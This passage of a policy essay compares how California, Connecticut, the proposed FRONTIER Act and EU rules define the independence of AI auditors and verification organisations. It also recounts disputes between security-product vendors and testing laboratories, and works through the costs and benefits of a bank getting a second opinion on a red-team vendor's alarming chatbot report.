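California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on 9 September that CIO Dive described as a framework for independent evaluation and audits. The stricter one, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law to register with the state's Government Operations Agency from January 2029. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from any audit in which a financial stake, a business tie, a job or some other connection could reasonably be thought to bias them. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as a conflict. Auditors also may not evaluate systems or controls they designed, built or ran for the client.

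If this law applied to the bank's chatbot, the tester could not audit it the following year once the bank had installed the filter. The law is less clear about the first report. Hoping to sell a filter is surely a business interest, and a regulator could reasonably decide that it impairs objectivity, but the law doesn't mention future sales. It also requires the auditor to describe, where appropriate, how to fix each deficiency, and a vendor could use that part of the report to describe its own product.

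The rule on jobs became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. An earlier version would have barred auditors from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars individual auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job there while they are taking part in an audit. The brother in Bak-Coleman's story would only have to wait until the evaluation was over to answer his sister's offer. The law does prevent people who left a company within the past year from auditing work they were responsible for there.

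AB 1405 creates a register of auditors but doesn't accredit them. Auditors describe their own services and methods, and the agency publishes the descriptions with a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct the problem. Employees of an audit firm may report it without losing their jobs. This should help, because they are the most likely to know that an audit was careless. But nobody routinely repeats any of the auditors' work, unlike in Gujarat, where engineers did. Licensed accountants are also exempt from the law's independence rules if they follow their own profession's.

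The second Californian law, SB 813, requires the same agency to publish, by January 2028, criteria for designating IVOs. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an IVO manages its conflicts of interest, is free from the tested company's control, and has no "operational or management dependence" on that company. An IVO may charge the company a market price but can't accept payment that depends on the result. The agency must also consider conflicts of interest when it decides how to suspend or remove an IVO.

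The agency has not yet written the criteria, so they could turn out to be strict or lax. It has to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know what a useful test looks like, but their employers may one day be tested under the criteria. The law doesn't require any company to use an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system went through an IVO audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

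The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), passed as HB 5222, creates a pilot programme with no more than five independent verification organisations (IVOs). The pilot provisions take effect in October 2027, and the pilot ends in March 2031. Applicants send their conflict-of-interest policies to the state's Department of Consumer Protection, and propose their own definition of acceptable risk and a way to measure it. The commissioner can withdraw approval from an IVO that turns out not to be "an independent third-party entity", which the law does not define.

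According to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy (2026), the last action on the bill was on 19 May, when it received a public act number. Connecticut assigns that number after both chambers pass a bill and before the governor acts on it, so the number alone doesn't prove that the governor signed it.

A company that passes can cite the verification in its defence if a private party sues over injury or damage within the scope of the IVO's checks, but not if the state's attorney general sues. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also to look for the IVO whose tests are easiest to pass, as banks once looked for the most lenient rating agency. The main protection is that the commissioner can remove an IVO if a serious weakness in its methods led to a verified model causing the harm the IVO was supposed to prevent, but this happens only after somebody has been hurt.

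Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification organizations (IVOs), says that verified products will carry a trusted seal of approval. Fathom takes no money from corporations, so it has no obvious financial stake in who wins the work. It also reports that Virginia has passed a law to study IVOs, though the law doesn't yet set a test of independence.

### The federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further than any of these laws and could replace some of them. It has separate rules for large and very large developers. A large developer, defined as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years, would need a yearly audit. The independence test for these audits is nearly the same as in Illinois, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the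 other.

Very large developers would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether their plans are good enough. The thresholds are $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of AI spending over three years. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, likes this arrangement because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute, where they would soon be out of date.

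An IVO would have to show the Commerce Department that it was independent "from the artificial intelligence industry" and report where its money came from. This test is much wider than independence from one developer. It could exclude a company like Accenture, which earns money from several developers' models. It might also exclude the bank's tester, since a firm that sells filters for chatbots is arguably part of the AI industry. The department would have 180 days to write rules that determine how broadly the phrase applies. If the rules excluded everyone who earns money from AI companies, few experienced evaluators would qualify.

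The bill also has a rule that could make IVOs harsher. An IVO would lose its licence if the models it verified turned out to pose an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, unless it showed that it had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer had failed to carry out. This gives a firm whose whole business depends on the licence a strong reason not to be lenient. But even an IVO with nothing to sell would have some reason to exaggerate. It is safer listing 50 possible deficiencies than the five it really worries about, and none of the listed grounds for losing a licence expressly concerns false alarms.

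*National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, says the Government Accountability Office would examine the market for IVOs every year, including their independence and how easily new ones can enter. Its greater concern is a shortage of IVOs. If only three firms qualify and every appointment takes nine months, developers with less money may not survive the wait. It also cites reports that OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of the bill, while Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks third-party audits aren't enough and wants the government to review the most advanced models itself. A company may well prefer a private evaluator to a government agency, though OpenAI's support doesn't make the bill bad.

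The bill was introduced on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined package might reach the House floor in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before new members take their seats in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

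The bill co-sponsored by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to Trahan's office. That could happen before the first Illinois audit begins. The bill has sponsors from both parties, so it or something like it could return once Democrats control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the states may move faster than Congress.

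### Europe's rules and the September accord

The EU's AI Act relies on notified bodies, private organisations that national authorities approve to check certain products before they go on sale. Article 31 requires them to be independent of the company they assess, of its competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. They and their senior managers may not design, develop, market or use high-risk AI systems, except those they need for their own work. They also may not do anything that might conflict with their independent judgement, particularly consultancy.

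These rules have applied since August 2025, but their reach is limited. Companies can check most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act themselves, including those that score people for loans. The Act doesn't require notified bodies to check general-purpose models like Claude or GPT, and a bank's customer chatbot would rarely need such a check either.

In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that may pose a risk to society as a whole. Under the code, an evaluator is independent if it doesn't depend on the developer and can reach conclusions free from the developer's control. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to another already known to be safe enough, or if the developer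 searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is sensible when so few people can do the work, but it also rewards a developer that doesn't search very hard. The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies and has had the power to fine them since August 2026.

The accord that six American companies signed with President Trump in September sets no test of independence, so each company can decide for itself whether its evaluator qualifies.

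| Text | Who judges independence | When it applies | What it does about selling remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, then the attorney general | January 2028 | No express bar. Looks at financial interests and how the auditor is paid |
| California AB 1405 | The auditor, then a state agency | January 2029 | No express bar, but the wide test of business ties might cover it |
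| California SB 813 | A state agency | Criteria due by January 2028 | No express bar. Looks at control, dependence and payment |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | The consumer protection commissioner | October 2027 | Leaves it to each applicant's own policy |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | The developer for audits, the Commerce Department for IVOs | Audits within a year of passing | Audits look at financial interests. The department would write conflict rules for IVOs |
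| EU AI Act, notified bodies | National authorities | Since August 2025 | Bars consultancy and any other conflicting activity |
| EU code of practice | The developer, supervised by the AI Office | Since 2025 for companies that signed | Looks at dependence and control |
| September 2026 accord | Each company | Since September 2026 | No rule |

Of the rules lawmakers have passed, only Europe's rules for notified bodies clearly cover the conflict the bank faced, and they don't apply to its chatbot. American lawmakers mostly worried that a developer would own, pay or hire a lenient auditor, and gave less thought to auditors that gain by frightening the developer. A bank that buys a red-team test will therefore have to guard against such auditors itself.

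### Product tests and the vendors who leave them

Buyers of security products have long used independent laboratories to get comparisons that no single vendor controls. The laboratory installs several vendors' products on identical computers and attacks them all the same way. It should also run harmless programs, because a product that blocks everything would get a perfect score for stopping attacks.

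Vendors can still influence the test. A laboratory needs a copy of the product and instructions for setting it up, and some vendors' licence terms forbid anyone to publish test results without permission. Many laboratories also charge vendors to take part or to advertise a good result.

NSS Labs, an American testing company, had a long dispute with CrowdStrike, a security software company, over tests of its Falcon product. CrowdStrike had paid NSS to test Falcon privately. In February 2017, when NSS was about to publish a comparison that included Falcon, CrowdStrike asked a federal court to stop publication, arguing that NSS had obtained the software improperly and that the test was incomplete. The judge refused, and NSS published a poor rating for Falcon.

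In 2018 NSS sued three vendors (CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET) and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body whose members include both vendors and testers. NSS accused them of conspiring to keep out laboratories that wouldn't test on the vendors' terms. They denied it, and the case never went to trial.

In May 2019 NSS settled its dispute with CrowdStrike and withdrew the 2017 result. It said the test was incomplete, the results were inaccurate, and Falcon had not been properly set up with its prevention features turned on. If true, this was a serious mistake, because the test could not have properly measured how well Falcon prevents attacks. But NSS made the statement as part of a settlement with a much richer company, so it is weaker evidence than a repeat test would have been. NSS closed in October 2020, blaming the pandemic.

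AMTSO's testing standard, adopted in 2018, tries to prevent such disputes. A laboratory that follows it publishes its plan in advance, notifies the vendors, lets them comment on the set-up and results, and discloses who paid. Under these rules, CrowdStrike could have pointed out the disabled features before publication. But a vendor with advance notice can tune its product for the test. Laboratories can reduce this problem by announcing the method and keeping the specific attacks secret. AMTSO checks whether a test followed the standard, not whether the result was right. Vendors also have a large say in AMTSO, so the companies under test helped write its rules.

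A vendor that dislikes a test can leave it. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, tests security products by imitating known groups of hackers, and publishes what each product detected. Vendors pay to take part, and MITRE doesn't rank them. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they wanted to put the effort into their products and customers. The number of vendors fell from 19 in 2024 to 11 in 2025.

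Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks may have skipped MITRE's 2025 evaluation because customers no longer learned anything new from it, rather than because they feared a bad result. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks had advertised excellent results from the year before, and because MITRE doesn't rank products, many vendors could claim to have won. Whatever their reason, buyers couldn't use MITRE's 2025 results to compare Microsoft's product with CrowdStrike's.

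An industry can also look better when its weaker products drop out of testing. Suppose five products each stop 90% of attacks and five stop 60%, for an average of 75%. If three of the weaker ones leave, the average rises to about 81%, although no product has improved. The same could happen with published AI evaluations as long as developers can choose whether to take part.

OWASP, a non-profit whose volunteers write widely used security guides, published criteria for choosing AI red-team vendors in 2026. Many of its volunteers work for companies that sell security products, because much of the expertise is there. A bank that uses any such checklist should also ask what the tester sells that could fix the flaws it might find, whether the tester's engineers earn commission, and whether it will hand over every result, including failed attacks.

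### One purchase, worked through

Suppose the bank that received the "critical" rating hasn't yet bought the filter. On the earlier figures, the filter costs £25,000 more than changing the chatbot's settings. It saves £50,000 for a bank that needs it and nothing for one that doesn't, and only 42% of this vendor's alarms are right.

The bank first asks for all 200 prompts, the chatbot's full answers, the number of attempts at each prompt and the rule for deciding what counted as a failure. This takes perhaps a day of somebody's time. The bank can then separate the two leaks from the 48 lesser failures. It confirms the leaks by entering those prompts again, and tells its engineers to repair the database connection at once, without waiting for the other checks.

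The bank then hires a second tester that sells no safeguards. Repeating all 200 prompts and judging every answer would cost about as much as the first test, so the second tester repeats only a sample. The bank chooses the sample because the vendor might pick the most frightening examples.

The bank has the second tester repeat both leaks and a random 12 of the other 48 failures, because a random ten of all 50 would have a 64% chance of including neither leak. The tester also repeats a random 30 of the 150 attacks that the chatbot had resisted, because a vendor may overlook flaws that its product can't fix. If 15 of those 150 attacks had really succeeded, the sample would have only about a 3% chance of missing them all. The second tester judges the answers without seeing the first firm's ratings, so that a rating of "critical" can't influence its judgment.

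The second tester also compares the filter with doing something cheaper. It runs three versions of the repaired chatbot on 200 new attacks that the vendor hasn't seen, and on 1,000 ordinary questions from customers. Suppose these are the results:

| Version of the chatbot | Successful attacks, out of 200 | Ordinary questions blocked, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings, no filter | 50 | 0 |
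| Changed settings, no filter | 9 | 2 |
| Original settings, with the filter | 4 | 12 |

The vendor could truthfully advertise that its filter stopped 92% of the attacks that had worked, but changing the settings stopped 82% of them. Spending the extra £25,000 on the filter would prevent five more successful attacks out of 200 and block ten more real customers in every 1,000. In this test, those five attacks produced only rude or off-topic answers. The second tester concludes that this bank doesn't need the filter.

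The second tester can be wrong too. Suppose it gives the right answer nine times in ten, whether or not the bank needs the filter. The effect is easiest to see with 720 banks that have all received the same alarming report:

| | Need the filter | Don't need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester recommends the filter | 300 | 420 | 720 |
| Second tester agrees | 270 | 42 | 312 |
| Second tester disagrees | 30 | 378 | 408 |

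If the second tester agrees, the chance that a bank needs the filter rises from 42% to 87% (270 of 312). If it disagrees, as it did here, the chance falls to 7% (30 of 408). Buying makes sense only if the chance is above 50%, so the second opinion determines whether the bank should buy the filter.

A well-informed bank would refuse the filter without a second opinion. If every bank had one, 312 of the 720 would buy the filter. The 270 that need it would gain £25,000 each and the 42 that don't would lose £25,000 each, for a net gain of £5.7 million. The second opinion is therefore worth an average of about £7,900 per bank across all 720.

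If the sample and the comparison cost £4,000, the bank is about £3,900 better off on average. If the bank insists on a full repeat for £12,000, it is about £4,100 worse off if the extra work doesn't make the answer more accurate, and even a perfect answer would be worth only about £10,400.

The second tester's skill matters as much as its price. A tester that is right only seven times in ten is worth about £2,900, so paying it £4,000 for a check would lose money even though it has no product to sell. The vendor's record matters too. Suppose a vendor is known to be right in 90% of its alarms, and a second tester that is right nine times in ten disagrees with it. The chance that the bank needs the filter is still 50%, so the bank might as well buy it. The check is then worth nothing, because neither answer would improve the bank's decision.

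If the £50,000 is a bank's yearly saving, each month spent waiting for the check also costs a bank that needs the filter about £4,200. But these figures cover only the bank. A check that loses the bank money may still be worth making when a mistake could expose thousands of account holders.

Finally, the bank bars the first firm from bidding for the repair. This comes too late to change the report, but it stops the firm from profiting from the alarm it raised. A bar works better if the bank puts it in the contract before the test begins and extends it to sister companies and referral fees.

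A firm barred from selling the filter will probably charge more for the test. It earns £23,000 on each filter, so if it expected one test in three to lead to a sale, it would want about £7,700 extra. A completely reliable report would be worth £7,500 to the bank, which started with a 30% chance of needing the filter and gaining £25,000 from it. The bar therefore roughly breaks even. Letting the firm sell, and paying £4,000 for a second opinion whenever it raises an alarm, is worth about £2,800 per test, since the firm raises an alarm with 72% of its customers. If the firm expected only one test in five to lead to a sale, the bar would cost £4,600 and the two approaches would be about equally good.

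A bank that checks a vendor's findings also helps protect the vendor's other customers. If exposure would cost this vendor £200,000, it stops gaining from exaggeration once the chance of exposure passes 10%. That chance could reach about 10% if one customer in nine hired a second tester that is right nine times in ten. But a vendor loses little when one bank quietly doesn't buy, so customers who check would have to tell others what they found, and the contract for the first test must allow this.
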